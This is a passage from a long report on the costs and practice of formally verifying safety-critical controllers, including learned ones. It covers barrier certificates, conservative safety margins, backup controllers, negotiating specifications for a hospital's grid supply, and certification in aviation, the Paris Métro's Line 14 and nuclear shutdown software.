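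Take the heated tank, which must never exceed 90 °C. Suppose training has produced a controller that uses full power up to 85 °C and then cuts it steadily, reaching zero at 90 °C, so that u = (90 − T)/5 in that range. The hottest the tank can be a minute later is 0.98T + 0.9 + 2u, which becomes

0.58T + 36.9

If the tank starts at 88 °C or below, B(T) = T − 88 satisfies the first condition. It also satisfies the second, because B is more than 2 at every temperature above 90 °C. For the third, a tank at 88 °C can be at most 0.58 × 88 + 36.9 = 87.94 °C at the next step, and a cooler tank will end up below that. At or below 85 °C, where the heater is on full, the tank can reach at most 86.2 °C. So a tank that starts at or below 88 °C stays at or below 88 °C as long as the model holds.

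The function B(T) = T − 87 fails as a certificate because a tank at 87 °C could reach 87.36 °C. The controller may still be safe. A failed certificate means only that the chosen function does not prove safety.

This proof comes before the controller runs and covers every choice it can make, whereas the gatekeeper checks each heater setting. With a thick heating element, B would also have to depend on the element's temperature, because a tank at 88 °C is in more danger if the element is still hot.

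A similar function, B, can put an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. If B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average from one step to the next, that probability is at most the value of B at the start. A starting value of 0.0001 would prove a risk of no more than 1 in 10,000.

### Why large systems are hard to certify

The direct way to check the third condition is to divide each variable's range into cells and check every combination. With 100 cells per variable, the tank needs 100 checks, and the tank with its heating element needs 10,000. Six variables need 100⁶, or 10¹², which would take about 12 days on a computer that does a million checks a second. Ten variables would take the same computer about three million years.

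Learned certificates avoid the grid. As *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates* explains, engineers train a neural network to satisfy the conditions at sampled states, then verify it over the whole state space. The verifier can calculate bounds on the network's output over a large region and subdivide the region only if those bounds don't settle whether the conditions hold. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives an exact test for ReLU networks, a common type, so a failed check can produce a real counterexample for the next round of training.

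Ammann hopes that certificates like these will make proofs about neural controllers practical, because checking a certificate is far easier than finding one. That is true of the tank, but neural networks can be hard to check too. In tests for *SCORE* (2026), methods that combined neural networks with general-purpose logic solvers could not handle more than two variables in ten minutes. *SCORE*'s own method handled 500, but it gives a statistical estimate, based on searching samples for the worst violations and estimating how bad the unseen ones could be. The test system was also linear, which made it easier than most plants.

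*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) has the largest of the recent results backed by a proof. It certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables and a traffic model with 1,000. The 2025 grid study by Tekeler and colleagues covered 8,316 buses but did not include an AI controller.

The 2026 method works only on *monotone* systems, in which a higher value now never leads to a lower value later. For example, more cars on a road now never mean fewer cars later. The tank is monotone under the controller above, which is why one check at 88 °C also covered every temperature from 85 to 88 °C. The method can check points along a boundary instead of searching the whole space, and under mild assumptions the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of variables. A bioreactor is not monotone in this simple sense, because extra sugar now can mean more cells,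 and so less sugar, tomorrow. The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can certify a plant, and it is more useful to ask whether the plant has some structure that the proof can exploit.

### What caution costs

A proof has to cover the worst case that the model allows, which is usually worse than anything that happens in practice. Klein and colleagues calculated that seL4 might take up to 481 microseconds to respond to a signal from a device, but the longest delay they observed was 95 microseconds. They attributed most of the gap to pessimism in the analysis. Anyone who relies on the bound still has to design for a delay about five times as long as the longest one observed.

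Verification can also slow a system down because the fastest code may not be verified yet. seL4's verified message-passing code took 227 processor cycles, while the team's best unverified version took 188. The faster version could in principle have been verified too, but each new optimisation meant more verification for a smaller gain.

In a physical plant, the cost of caution depends on what the model can justify assuming about rare events. In the reactor example, the learned controller's margin of three standard deviations keeps the risk of exceeding 100 °C to 0.135%, but only if the fluctuations follow a bell curve. If engineers know only the mean and the standard deviation σ, they have to use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every possible distribution:

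P(temperature ≥ mean + kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.00135 gives k² ≈ 740, so k is about 27. With σ at 0.8 °C, the margin grows from 2.4 °C to 21.8 °C. The table also shows the calculation under two intermediate assumptions. In every case, each degree is worth an illustrative £100,000 a year and ordinary MPC still runs at 97 °C.

| What the model justifies assuming | Standard deviations needed | Average temperature | Yearly gain over MPC |
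|---|---|---|---|
| A bell curve | 3 | 97.6 °C | £60,000 |
| Chance of exceeding kσ is at most e^(−k²/2) | 3.6 | 97.1 °C | £9,000 |
| One symmetric peak | 12.8 | 89.7 °C | −£730,000 |
| Only the mean and standard deviation | 27.2 | 78.2 °C | −£1,880,000 |

Even the assumption in the second row, which is only slightly weaker than assuming a bell curve, removes most of the profit. In the last row, the reactor earns £1.6 million a year less than under manual control.

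Cantelli's inequality requires such a wide safety margin because it must hold even for a reactor that stays almost exactly at its average temperature 99.865% of the time and is 21.8 °C hotter for the rest. A runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up the reaction and the reaction releases more heat, behaves roughly like this, and the mean and standard deviation cannot rule it out. A physical argument might, for instance by showing that the cooling system can always remove heat faster than the reaction produces it. If such an argument proved that the temperature never rises more than 2.4 °C above its average, the reactor could run at 97.6 °C again, with no risk of a breach within the model. In this example, knowing that limit is worth £1.9 million a year to an operator who needs a proof of safety.

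The comparison is also unfair to the verified controller, because MPC and the manual operators keep their three-sigma margins without having to justify assuming a normal distribution. A strict standard makes steadier control more valuable, but only if competitors have to meet it too. If a regulator required everyone to use Cantelli's inequality, MPC would need a margin of 27.2 °C, and the learned controller could run 5.4 °C hotter than MPC. Its advantage over MPC would then be £540,000 a year instead of £60,000, provided the reactor still worked at such low temperatures.

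### How a backup controller limits the loss

As with the tank, only the backup and the rule that decides when it takes over need a proof. The main controller can therefore run the reactor as close to the limit as ordinary statistics justify, as long as the backup can provably return the reactor to safety from any state in which it takes over.

The operator then loses output only while the backup is running. If that is 5% of the time and the backup performs 20% worse, the overall loss is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%, which is half the gain from a learned controller that improves output by 2%. If the backup runs 10% of the time, the loss cancels the whole gain. One false alarm a day is enough to reach 5% if the backup keeps control for 72 minutes each time.

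Doubt about the model makes handovers more frequent. Suppose the learned controller holds the reactor at 97.6 °C on average, with readings that follow a bell curve, and the backup can provably keep it below 100 °C if it takes over at 99 °C. About 4% of readings are above 99 °C. If engineers are less sure of the cooling system and have to lower the takeover point to 98.5 °C, the share rises to 13%. If the backup is in charge only for those readings and performs 20% worse, the loss grows from 0.8% to 2.6%, which is more than the 2% gain. Slow verification also makes handovers more frequent in a design like Dalrymple's, where the backup takes over whenever a check runs out of time.

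The choice of backup matters just as much. In the reactor example, the learned controller earns £60,000 a year more than MPC. If the backup is manual control at 94 °C, running it 5% of the time costs £18,000 a year. If the backup is an emergency shutdown and the reactor earns £5 million a year (also illustrative), the same 5% costs £250,000. With MPC at 97 °C as the backup, it would cost only £3,000. A robust MPC controller comes with its own proof, so it could work very well as the backup if that proof allows a margin that narrow. However, a plant with robust MPC already gets most of the benefit without the learned controller.

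## Writing and negotiating the specification

A flawless proof is worth little if the specified requirement is wrong. Ammann expects that as machines do more of the proving, trust will increasingly depend on the specification and its assumptions, which people have to check themselves. Although one engineer can draft a specification in an afternoon, getting the people it affects to agree on it can take years, and the delay may cost more than the proof.

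### From plain words to a formula

Suppose a verified controller is to run a regional grid, and the managers of a hospital ask for one thing: "do not black out the hospital". (The numbers in this example are illustrative.) Nobody can promise that, because a digger may cut the cable, so the requirement has to become a limit on a probability:

P(the hospital loses its grid supply for more than 30 minutes at a stretch during a year) ≤ 1/1,000

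The formula settles several things that the managers never mentioned. It doesn't count short outages, because the hospital has a generator for its operating theatres and intensive care, and the managers think the other wards can cope for half an hour. It also doesn't count voltage dips that switch off the scanners but leave the lights on.

The period also matters, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is about 4% over a building's forty-year life. If the region has 50 hospitals with the same limit, the chance that at least one has a long outage could be as high as 5% a year. The formula would also permit all 50 to have long outages together once in 1,000 years, which would be far worse. Nuclear and aviation engineers distinguish these cases with F-N curves, which plot how often accidents kill N or more people. In a 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple's programme asked researchers to adapt such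 curves to high-stakes AI.

The limit may also be impossible to meet. If storms alone give the hospital a 0.5% chance of a long outage each year, no controller can meet a limit of 0.1%. Dalrymple's comparison with doing nothing would exclude the storm risk, but doing nothing on a grid could cause a blackout, so the present control system is a better baseline. Even then, the parties have to choose whether to limit the increase in total risk or the risk of outages that the old system would have avoided. If the new controller prevented every winter outage but had a 0.4% chance of causing a summer one, the hospital's total risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.4%, but the risk of outages that the old system would have avoided would be four times the limit.

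Finally, someone must accept the remaining risk. If the generator fails to start one time in 100, intensive care has only a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of losing power in a long outage. That figure depends on the hospital paying to maintain the generator. The grid company wants the specification to assume a working generator, while the hospital prefers a stricter limit and a smaller maintenance bill.

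Britain has recently written a real requirement of this kind. The UK government's *Introducing a new 'Electricity System Restoration Standard'* (2021) announced a target for restoring power after a nationwide failure. According to the government, a task group had weighed the cost of a robust restoration process against an unlikely but very damaging risk. *Grid Code (GC) GC0156* (2024), from the energy regulator Ofgem, describes the standard as requiring the grid's operator to be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. NESO, the operator, defines the 60% target more precisely, as 60% of *peak* national demand across each of seven regions.

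The target leaves important choices open. NESO shows that it complies by modelling a range of plausible bad scenarios and taking the average restoration time. If half of the scenarios took 12 hours and the other half 34, the average would be 23 hours, even though half of them missed the target. The 60% target also doesn't specify whether the hospital is among the first to get its power back. An older standard for local networks has a similar gap. According to National Grid, the standard's structure still reflects a 1978 analysis that assumed customers' needs are all alike.

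### Finding what the draft leaves out

People rarely mention such details unless asked. *Elicitation* means drawing them out, and it usually starts with interviews, like those HASH held with supply-chain planners.

Edge cases reveal further requirements. The formula allows the hospital to have two 25-minute outages an hour apart, but the hospital's engineer may know that the emergency batteries need six hours to recharge. The drafters can also start from the formula and look for counterexamples, which are behaviours that satisfy it but are plainly wrong. For example, a controller could cut off the hospital for 29 minutes every evening, when electricity is expensive, without breaking the rule. The drafters could limit the total minutes lost in a year, but they would then have to decide whether planned maintenance counts.

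Review by independent experts helps, but experts also miss flaws. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification, rated "strong" by expert reviewers, for a program that lists the elements two lists have in common. It required every element in the answer to appear in both lists, with no repeats. But it didn't require the answer to include *all* the shared elements, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

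An automated check found the mistake by testing the specification against examples of correct behaviour, which it should accept, and altered versions, which it should reject. For the hospital, engineers could take records from several years that everyone considers acceptable, lengthen or multiply the outages in them, and count how many of the harmful versions the formula rejects. In the evaluation that Lahiri describes, such checks also found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two with copy-and-paste errors. The method can only find problems that the alterations expose, so it would not reveal the problem with the batteries unless someone thought of repeated outages.

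### How the Nash bargaining solution works

Parties who understand the specification may still disagree about it, because a stricter limit for the hospital makes the grid less profitable. The 2024 call included a request for "quantitative bargaining solutions" to differences that stakeholders cannot reconcile. The best known is one mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

Suppose two parties can divide 100 between them if they agree. Without a deal, the first would get 10 and the second 30. The 100 might be £100,000 a year that a grid company and a hospital could share by running the lines closer to their limits and spending some of the savings on a better generator. Nash's solution chooses the shares x and y that maximise the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks:

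(x − 10)(y − 30), where x + y = 100

The fallbacks add up to 40, so a deal creates an extra 60. The product of the parties' gains is largest when each gains 30 (30 × 30 = 900), which gives them 40 and 60. An equal split of 50 each would give a product of only 40 × 20 = 800.

Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. No other deal can be better for both parties. Parties in identical positions get identical results. The units in which each party measures its benefit make no difference. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the outcome. The solution assumes that the parties know what each outcome is worth to one another and that they will keep to the deal.

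A result can meet these conditions and still be unfair in the everyday sense. A hospital without a generator gets a worse deal than one with a generator because its fallback is poor, even though its patients are in more danger. Caution also weakens a party's bargaining position. If four times the gain is worth only twice as much to the first party, the solution becomes 30 and 70.

A party can profit by overstating its fallback. If the first party claims that it would get 30 without a deal instead of 10, the apparent gain from a deal shrinks to 40 and each party gets 50. The first party's share rises by 10, half of the amount it exaggerated by. But if the first party claims 45 and the second claims 65, no deal seems possible, and they lose the 60 that a deal would have created. Independent checks on the fallbacks, such as actual price quotes for a generator, would reduce this risk. Ammann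 wants bargaining methods that still work when information about preferences and attitudes to risk is incomplete.

A party absent from the negotiation gets nothing. Suppose the deal does harm worth 20 to patients who have no say. The two negotiators still settle on 40 and 60, because the formula includes only their own gains. They would do the same if the harm were 80, which is more than the whole benefit of the deal. If the patients could also refuse the deal, and the harm were 20, they would receive about 33: 20 to make up for the harm, plus a third of the remaining 40.

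### Voting on a limit

When a specification affects thousands of people, they cannot all have a veto, but they can vote. For choosing a single number, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) points to rules based on the median, which limit the influence of extreme or tactical votes. If five parties propose maximum outages of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the median is 30. The last party would gain nothing by asking for 1,000 minutes instead, because the median would stay at 30, whereas the average would rise from 72 minutes to 224. But the median ignores how much the answer matters to each party. If the party that proposed 10 minutes is a hospital, it may need that limit far more than the others need their longer ones.

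The hospital's formula requires choosing what to measure and where to set the limit at the same time, and Bachmann and colleagues know of no method for doing this. They also do not settle who counts as a stakeholder, which could decide the result because adding two more power companies to the vote might move the median to 60 minutes.

ARIA has funded six teams to work on such questions, according to the web page of Dalrymple's programme. One of the projects, led by Markus Brill, supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), which presents voting rules designed to protect minorities. Each person ranks the options and states which are acceptable. Suppose 100 people consider ten possible specifications. Seventy-five accept all ten, but the other 25, who are patients, accept none and rank them in the same order. A simple majority vote would approve all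 ten. Under the rule that Dong and colleagues favour, the patients' power to block an option depends on the ratio of objectors to supporters, here 25 to 75, or a third, so they can rule out the three options they like least. The rule also excludes any option that fewer than half of the voters accept.

Dong and colleagues tested several rules on data about elections, AI ethics, self-driving cars and kidney transplants, as well as on synthetic votes. In 37 of 60 cases about kidney transplant priorities, majority voting admitted at least one option that a minority should have been able to block, which their own rule never did. However, they assume that people vote honestly, and none of their data concerned the safety of a physical system. Nobody yet knows how to calculate the full set of acceptable options when the options vary continuously, as limits on the length and probability of outages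 do.

### How long three British grid rules took

Official records show how long agreement can take. The Grid Code sets the technical rules for connecting to and using Britain's transmission network, and Ofgem must approve any changes to it. Ofgem's *Grid Code (GC) GC0137* (2022) approved a voluntary specification for equipment, such as batteries, that can steady the grid as a conventional generator does. GC0156 set out the duties needed to meet the restoration target. Ofgem's *GC0169* (2026) approved changes left over from an earlier revision, which National Grid ESO's *GC0169* describes as "non specialist".

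| Change | Proposed | Approved | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GC0137, steadying the grid | 10 December 2019 | 31 January 2022 | almost 26 months |
| GC0156, restoring power | 9 February 2022 | 5 February 2024 | 24 months |
| GC0169, leftover changes | by 19 June 2024 | 22 April 2026 | at least 22 months |

The workgroup for GC0156 disagreed mainly about who should pay for resilience, so drafting was not the main obstacle. It met sixteen times and considered two versions that differed in only one respect. One required power stations, storage sites and interconnectors that take instructions from the operator to withstand 72 hours without outside power, with exceptions where this was too expensive or impossible. The other required only a plan for restarting and left the operator to pay for any extra resilience by contract.

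Most of the workgroup and eight of the ten review panel members preferred contracts. Ofgem overruled them, arguing that the operator would need contracts with so many sites that their owners could charge excessive prices. In Nash's terms, an operator with a legal duty and few other suppliers has a very poor fallback. The operator's modelling had also suggested that 48 hours would restore power just as quickly on average as 72, but Ofgem accepted the 72 hours because a real blackout might not resemble the modelled ones.

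The meetings took up at most 16 of the 418 days between the proposal and the workgroup's vote. During that time the government asked 670 power stations what 72 hours of resilience would cost them, and 290 replied. Two public consultations lasted more than five weeks each. Ofgem took another 196 days to decide after receiving the final report. The whole process will have lasted five years and nine months, from the government's announcement to the deadline for meeting the target at the end of 2026.

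GC0137 was slow even though it was voluntary and all seven replies to the final consultation supported it. It also left out the hardest part, which is how large each equipment response must be. It defines the types of response that equipment must provide and leaves further detail to a later guide. A verifier could not use such a rule until someone supplied the numbers.

Three changes to one country's grid code are not a representative sample. Someone who owns a heated tank and bears all the risk could settle on a specification in days. Agreeing on one for a shared network's controller is more likely to involve delays like these, and approval by a safety regulator may take even longer.

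### What delay costs

At a discount rate of 8%, £1 received in three years is worth about 79p today (£1/1.08³). A three-year delay therefore cuts the value of a permanent benefit by 21%. If the equipment will be obsolete after year ten regardless, the delay also shortens its useful life. Income of £1 a year for ten years is worth £6.71 today, but the income from years four to ten is worth only £4.13, so the loss is 38%.

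The two losses are equal in money because the operator misses the first three years of savings in both cases. For the transfer limit worth £24 million a year, each loss is £62 million. The percentages differ because the permanent saving is worth £300 million and the ten-year saving only £161 million. If the ten years begin only when the controller starts operating, the loss is 21% again, or £33 million.

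The effect on profit can be much greater. Suppose a controller saves £1 million a year until year ten and costs £4.5 million to model, prove and install (illustrative figures). Without a delay, the operator makes a profit of £2.2 million in today's money. If the operator spends the £4.5 million and then waits three years for agreement on the specification, it loses about £0.4 million. If it waits for agreement before spending the money, it still makes about £0.6 million. Operators therefore have good reason to settle the specification before they pay for a proof, though they may first need at least a rough model to find out which limits the controller could meet.

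### What AI can and cannot speed up

AI can already do much of the drafting. In one study that Lahiri cites, conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a set of large Java projects. Another system translated written descriptions of 20 network formats into formal specifications, then used those to generate programs that provably handle the formats correctly. Much of this evidence comes from GPT-4 and other older models, so current systems would probably do better.

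AI can also help people work out what they want a program to do. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri worked on, writes several programs from the same request and looks for inputs on which they give different results. It then asks the user which result is right. If the request is to find the elements two lists share, it might ask whether an element that appears twice in both should appear twice in the answer. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. A similar tool could ask the hospital's managers about two short outages in quick succession before anyone builds a model.

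But Lahiri stresses that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. TiCoder has one user, but a grid has many, who may give conflicting answers. The tool would help by revealing the disagreement sooner, but it could not settle whether the hospital or the grid company should pay for the generator. Lahiri's examples are also mostly small, self-contained programs, and specifying changes to large existing systems is still an open problem.

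If AI had halved the period before the workgroup's vote on GC0156, the change would have taken about 17 months instead of 24. Saving more time would mean shortening the consultations or Ofgem's deliberations. *Habermolt* (2026) describes one way to try, a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of people who are not present. According to the paper, when AI only mediates between people, human attention still limits how many can take part. Agents might quickly identify drafts that most people would reject, but the hospital and the regulator would still have to decide for themselves whether to accept the remaining risk, because they would have to answer for it after an outage.

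## Certification in aviation, railways and nuclear control

A grid operator that has settled its specification still needs a regulator to accept the proof. Aviation, railways and nuclear power have decades of experience with this step, because a software error in any of them can kill many people. Companies in all three industries have paid heavily to show that their software is safe, and some have paid for mathematical proofs. Whether this spending supports the economic claim depends on why they paid, because a purchase required by a rule is little evidence of what a factory or a warehouse would do without such a rule.

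### What DO-178C requires

Makers of airliner software follow DO-178C, a standard that aviation authorities use to certify aircraft. LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing* explains that engineers first work out how badly a failure could affect the aircraft and the people in it. The worst case sets the software's level, from A to E, which determines how thoroughly they must test the code. The last column shows the fewest tests that could satisfy the rule for a decision that depends on four conditions, such as whether to open a valve.

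| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | Each condition, shown to change the decision by itself | 5 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Each decision, both ways | 2 |
| C | Discomfort or minor injuries, more work for the crew | Every statement in the code | 1 |
| D | Inconvenience | No set share of the code | – |
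| E | None | Nothing | – |

Figures for the cost of each level tend to come from companies that sell certification tools, and better-placed sources give only the total cost of verification. In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues at Airbus (2018) put verification at about 70% of the cost of developing avionics software, more than twice as much as everything else. In *Testing or Formal Verification*, Moy and Ledinot (2013) cite a NASA document that puts it at up to seven times the cost of other development activities.

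The spending seems to have improved safety considerably. According to Moy and Ledinot, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements since the previous version of the standard appeared in 1992. But some of the spending may go to compliance work that doesn't improve safety. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) argues that an explicit safety case, a written argument tailored to one system, could give stronger assurance for less money by cutting unnecessary work. It also gives a reason for caution, since a review of a 2006 military air crash found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

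### Proof in place of unit tests at Airbus and Dassault

A unit test runs a single function on chosen inputs and compares the result with the requirements. Airbus began moving formal methods from research into its software teams in 2001, and later replaced some of these tests with what it calls unit proof. The standard at the time didn't provide for this, so the company had to persuade the authorities to accept proof as an alternative way of complying. DO-178C followed in 2011 with a supplement, DO-333, that explicitly allows proof in place of tests.

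Brahmi and colleagues give a real example, a function that reports whether a data transfer has finished. The engineer works through three steps:

1. Write the requirement as a formula. The function must read a hardware register exactly once, then return "busy" if one bit is set, "error" if only a second bit is set, and "OK" otherwise.
2. Write the function in the programming language C.
3. Give both to a proof tool, which shows that the code meets the formula for every possible value of the register. The tool also checks that the three cases leave no value out.

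A tester would have tried a few values of the register and needed evidence that the tests covered the code. DO-333 replaces that evidence with four checks. Engineers must justify every assumption behind the proof, show that the requirements specify an output for every input, show that no result depends on data it shouldn't, and look for unreachable code by hand. None of these checks will find a requirement that everyone forgot, which is a serious gap because, according to Moy and Ledinot, errors in aircraft already flying tend to come from the requirements rather than the code.

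Airbus used unit proof on parts of the critical software of the A380, the A400M and the A350. Moy and Ledinot report that it took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can easily rerun a proof after a change. They give no figure, and they have an interest in the result, since Ledinot worked for Dassault, Moy for a company that develops proof tools, and one of their co-authors for Airbus. Five years later, Brahmi and colleagues described the effect on efficiency as limited so far, partly because preparing inputs for the tools took so much work.

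They responded by automating the preparation as well, aiming to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. By 2018 they had not met that target but were confident of a 50% cut on the first two projects, where about 90% of the code was suitable for proof and about 90% of the proofs ran automatically. If design and unit verification cost £4 million of a £10 million project (an illustrative split), halving that cost would save £2 million. These savings were expectations, and Airbus had no firm productivity measurements yet.

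Dassault tried out proofs that abnormal inputs could not break the internal assumptions of the flight control software for its Falcon business jets. An expert needed about a person-month to set up the analysis. The manual review it replaced also took about a person-month, but engineers had to repeat it for every release. Dassault therefore saved nothing on the first release and about a person-month on each later one, provided no major design change forced the expert to start again.

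It is unclear whether either company would have paid for proofs without the rule. DO-178 required most of the work that the proofs replaced, so the standard created much of the cost that they reduced.

### How the B method worked on Paris Métro Line 14

Line 14 opened in October 1998 with trains that can run without drivers. A computer beside each section of track sets how far each train may go, and an error could cause a collision. The developers wrote the safety-critical software with the *B method*, in which engineers turn a mathematical specification into code in small steps, proving at each step that the new version satisfies the previous one's specification.

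At the top level, the specification might require only that two trains never hold permission to enter the same block of track. A lower level replaces this with lists and loops that a computer can run. The engineers must then prove that the loops never grant a permission that the top level forbids. Each statement they have to prove is called a *proof obligation*. The lowest level is so close to ordinary code that a program can translate it into the programming language Ada.

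Boulanger and Gallardo (2000), in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, count about 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proof obligations, all of them proved. Software proved most of these automatically. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a system safety mailing list, says that people had to guide 8.1% of the proofs, which took 7.1 person-months, or about half an hour for each of roughly 2,250 proofs. This figure leaves out the time spent writing the specification and the model, which was probably much longer. According to Mentre (2014), in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, the share that needed guidance was 3.3% on a comparable project.

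With the proofs complete, the supplier, Matra Transport International, dropped its unit and integration tests and kept only tests of whole functions. RATP, the public company that runs the Métro, did not rely on the proofs alone. Boulanger and Gallardo describe its separate check, which ran more than 5,000 simulator tests during development. It produced 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies across three versions of the software. The developers corrected the safety-critical ones before the final release. People often say that nobody found a bug in the software after the proofs were complete. That claim and RATP's findings can both be true, because software can be correctly proved to meet a specification that is itself flawed.

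The software has an excellent service record. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, writes that it had never needed modification since entering service. CLEARSY, which sells the proof tool, says in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* that it has remained reliable for more than 25 years. But if each of the line's original 19 trains ran for 5,000 hours a year (an illustrative figure), they had run for a total of 1.7 million hours by 2016. By the 3/N rule, even a perfect record shows only that dangerous failures occur less than about once in 570,000 train-hours. Any confidence beyond that has to come from the proofs and the checks on the specification.

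### How much of the gain came from the proof

Most of Line 14's economic gain probably came from automation. Boulanger's slides, *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*, give an interval of 85 seconds between automatic trains, or 42 trains an hour. If drivers could manage only 105 seconds, automation would let the line run about 24% more trains. It also saves wages. The proof does neither by itself, so it contributed to this gain only if the line could not have run automatically without it.

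The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, strongly recommends formal methods for the most critical programs but also accepts a process based entirely on testing. Several of RATP's later suppliers won contracts for signalling and train control without using the B method.

Suppose automation is worth €20 million a year, or about €250 million over twenty years at a 5% discount rate. Suppose also that conventional testing of the software would cost €12 million and the B method would cost €10 million. If the line would open on the same day either way, the proof is worth €2 million. If testing would have delayed the opening by six months, the proof is worth another €10 million, which brings its value to about a twentieth of the value of automation. The actual split may differ a lot, but crediting formal verification with the whole benefit of a driverless line would repeat the mistake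 of comparing a verified controller with manual operation.

### Why RATP paid for proofs

RATP is the clearest case in the three industries of a buyer that wanted proofs for its own reasons. In the late 1980s, its first software-based train control system had finished its planned tests when track trials revealed unsafe behaviour. Experts then tried to prove the software correct. *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* (Dmitrieva, 2014) reports that they found ten unsafe bugs that testing had missed. RATP paid in 1993 to turn the B method's tools into an industrial product and then required Matra to use the method on Line 14, both before EN 50128 was introduced in 2001.

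Suppliers were less keen. Bonvoisin reports that only two of them used B in the early 2000s, and European procurement law prevented RATP from insisting on it. RATP could only ask for B or a method of equal proving power. When some suppliers chose tools that could not prove anything, RATP developed a separate proof tool and gave it to them. From 2010, RATP also ran its own proofs of properties of suppliers' finished software, and each time it found unsafe bugs that the earlier checks had missed.

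These later proofs cost about as much as conventional validation the first time and much less after each change. Overall, replacing tests with proofs cut the validation workload by about 25%. As an illustration, if a system went through four versions that would each cost €1 million to validate by testing, a 25% overall saving would mean that the first still cost €1 million and the other three cost about €670,000 each. This is the buyer's own account, since Bonvoisin managed the RATP department responsible for safety and reliability, but a buyer has less reason to exaggerate than a tool seller.

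RATP is an unusual buyer, though. It runs the trains it orders, so it would bear the consequences of a collision, and it keeps its systems for decades, so it can recover the cost over many changes to them. It also had to satisfy the safety authorities. No rule required a proof, but the proofs replaced tests that were used to meet a required safety level.

### Darlington's shutdown software

The Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario was the first in Canada to use software to decide when to shut down a reactor. It had two independent shutdown systems. According to Kelly's slides, *Parnas Tables*, one system had 7,000 lines of Fortran and the other 13,000 of Pascal, and the regulator was raising concerns by 1987. The utility, Ontario Hydro, had tested the software thoroughly, but the requirements documents lacked detail and the regulator had never assessed such a system.

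Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011) describe what followed in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*. On the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, engineers wrote a precise mathematical description of what each system should do. A team of analysts worked out from the code what each part of the program actually did and recorded this in tables. A second, independent team compared the tables with the description and investigated every difference. The engineers then took the regulator through the results.

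The regulator granted a conditional licence in 1990. Ontario Hydro could not change the software, because checking any change might have meant repeating the whole exercise, and it had to redesign both systems within a few years. The station was ready to run by the time the licence came, and Wassyng and colleagues call the delay "extremely costly" but give no figure.

A rough calculation suggests why the delay mattered more than the analysis. If a 900 MW reactor earns $40 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, each idle day costs $864,000. Proving 20,000 lines of code at seL4's cost of $327 a line would cost $6.5 million, less than the loss from eight idle days. These figures are only illustrative, because Darlington's analysis used a different method at a different time. An owner in this position would pay almost any plausible price for a proof that brought the licence forward by a month,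 but only because the regulator has the power to keep the station shut.

Ontario Hydro had not asked for the analysis before the regulator raised its doubts, but afterwards it invested in doing the job properly. Engineers wrote the new requirements as mathematical tables from the start, checked the design against the requirements and the code against the design, and proved results for ranges of constants so that small changes to them would need no new proof. The regulator agreed to the process in advance, then checked a part of the finished software that the developers could not predict. Wassyng and colleagues say this worked much better than the first attempt, and that researchers who judge the approach by that attempt are misled. This is good evidence that verification costs less when engineers plan for it, although the redesign was a condition of the licence.

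### Sizewell B and the British rules

At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, a computer-based primary system would protect the reactor against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would cover the more likely ones, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1989). A later answer, *Sizewell B* in Hansard, says that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the operator use the primary system's software without an acceptable safety case. Specialists analysed the code with MALPAS, a tool that compares a program with its specification. The station began generating in February 1995, according to ONR (2025), Britain's current nuclear regulator.

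The secondary system lowered the level of reliability that had to be shown for the software. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary system must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands and the secondary no more than once in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in 10 million demands. Testing alone would require about 30,000 failure-free demands to support the primary system's figure, but about 30 million to support the combined figure for software working by itself. A simple second system can therefore replace much of the assurance the software would otherwise need, as a cut-out switch does for the heated tank.

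MathWorks' *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace* explains that British practice still requires independent analysis for the most safety-critical class of software and expects it for the next. At Hinkley Point C, now under construction, an independent party must assess the protection software before the reactors are fuelled. Atkins, the engineering firm that won the contract, expected the work to be the largest proof ever done with MALPAS, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reports.

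The case for such analysis is technical as well as legal. Tests are unlikely to reveal a bug that occurs once a century, as the safety assessor Adelard points out in *Looking for needles in haystacks* (2026). But an operator might never see such a bug either, so a firm that counts only its own likely losses has little reason to look for one.

### Rules for learned components in late 2026

None of these rules was written for neural networks, and their replacements are still incomplete. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). These levels describe what the AI does and are unrelated to the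 software levels A to E. A controller that acts without people seems to fall outside Levels 1 and 2.

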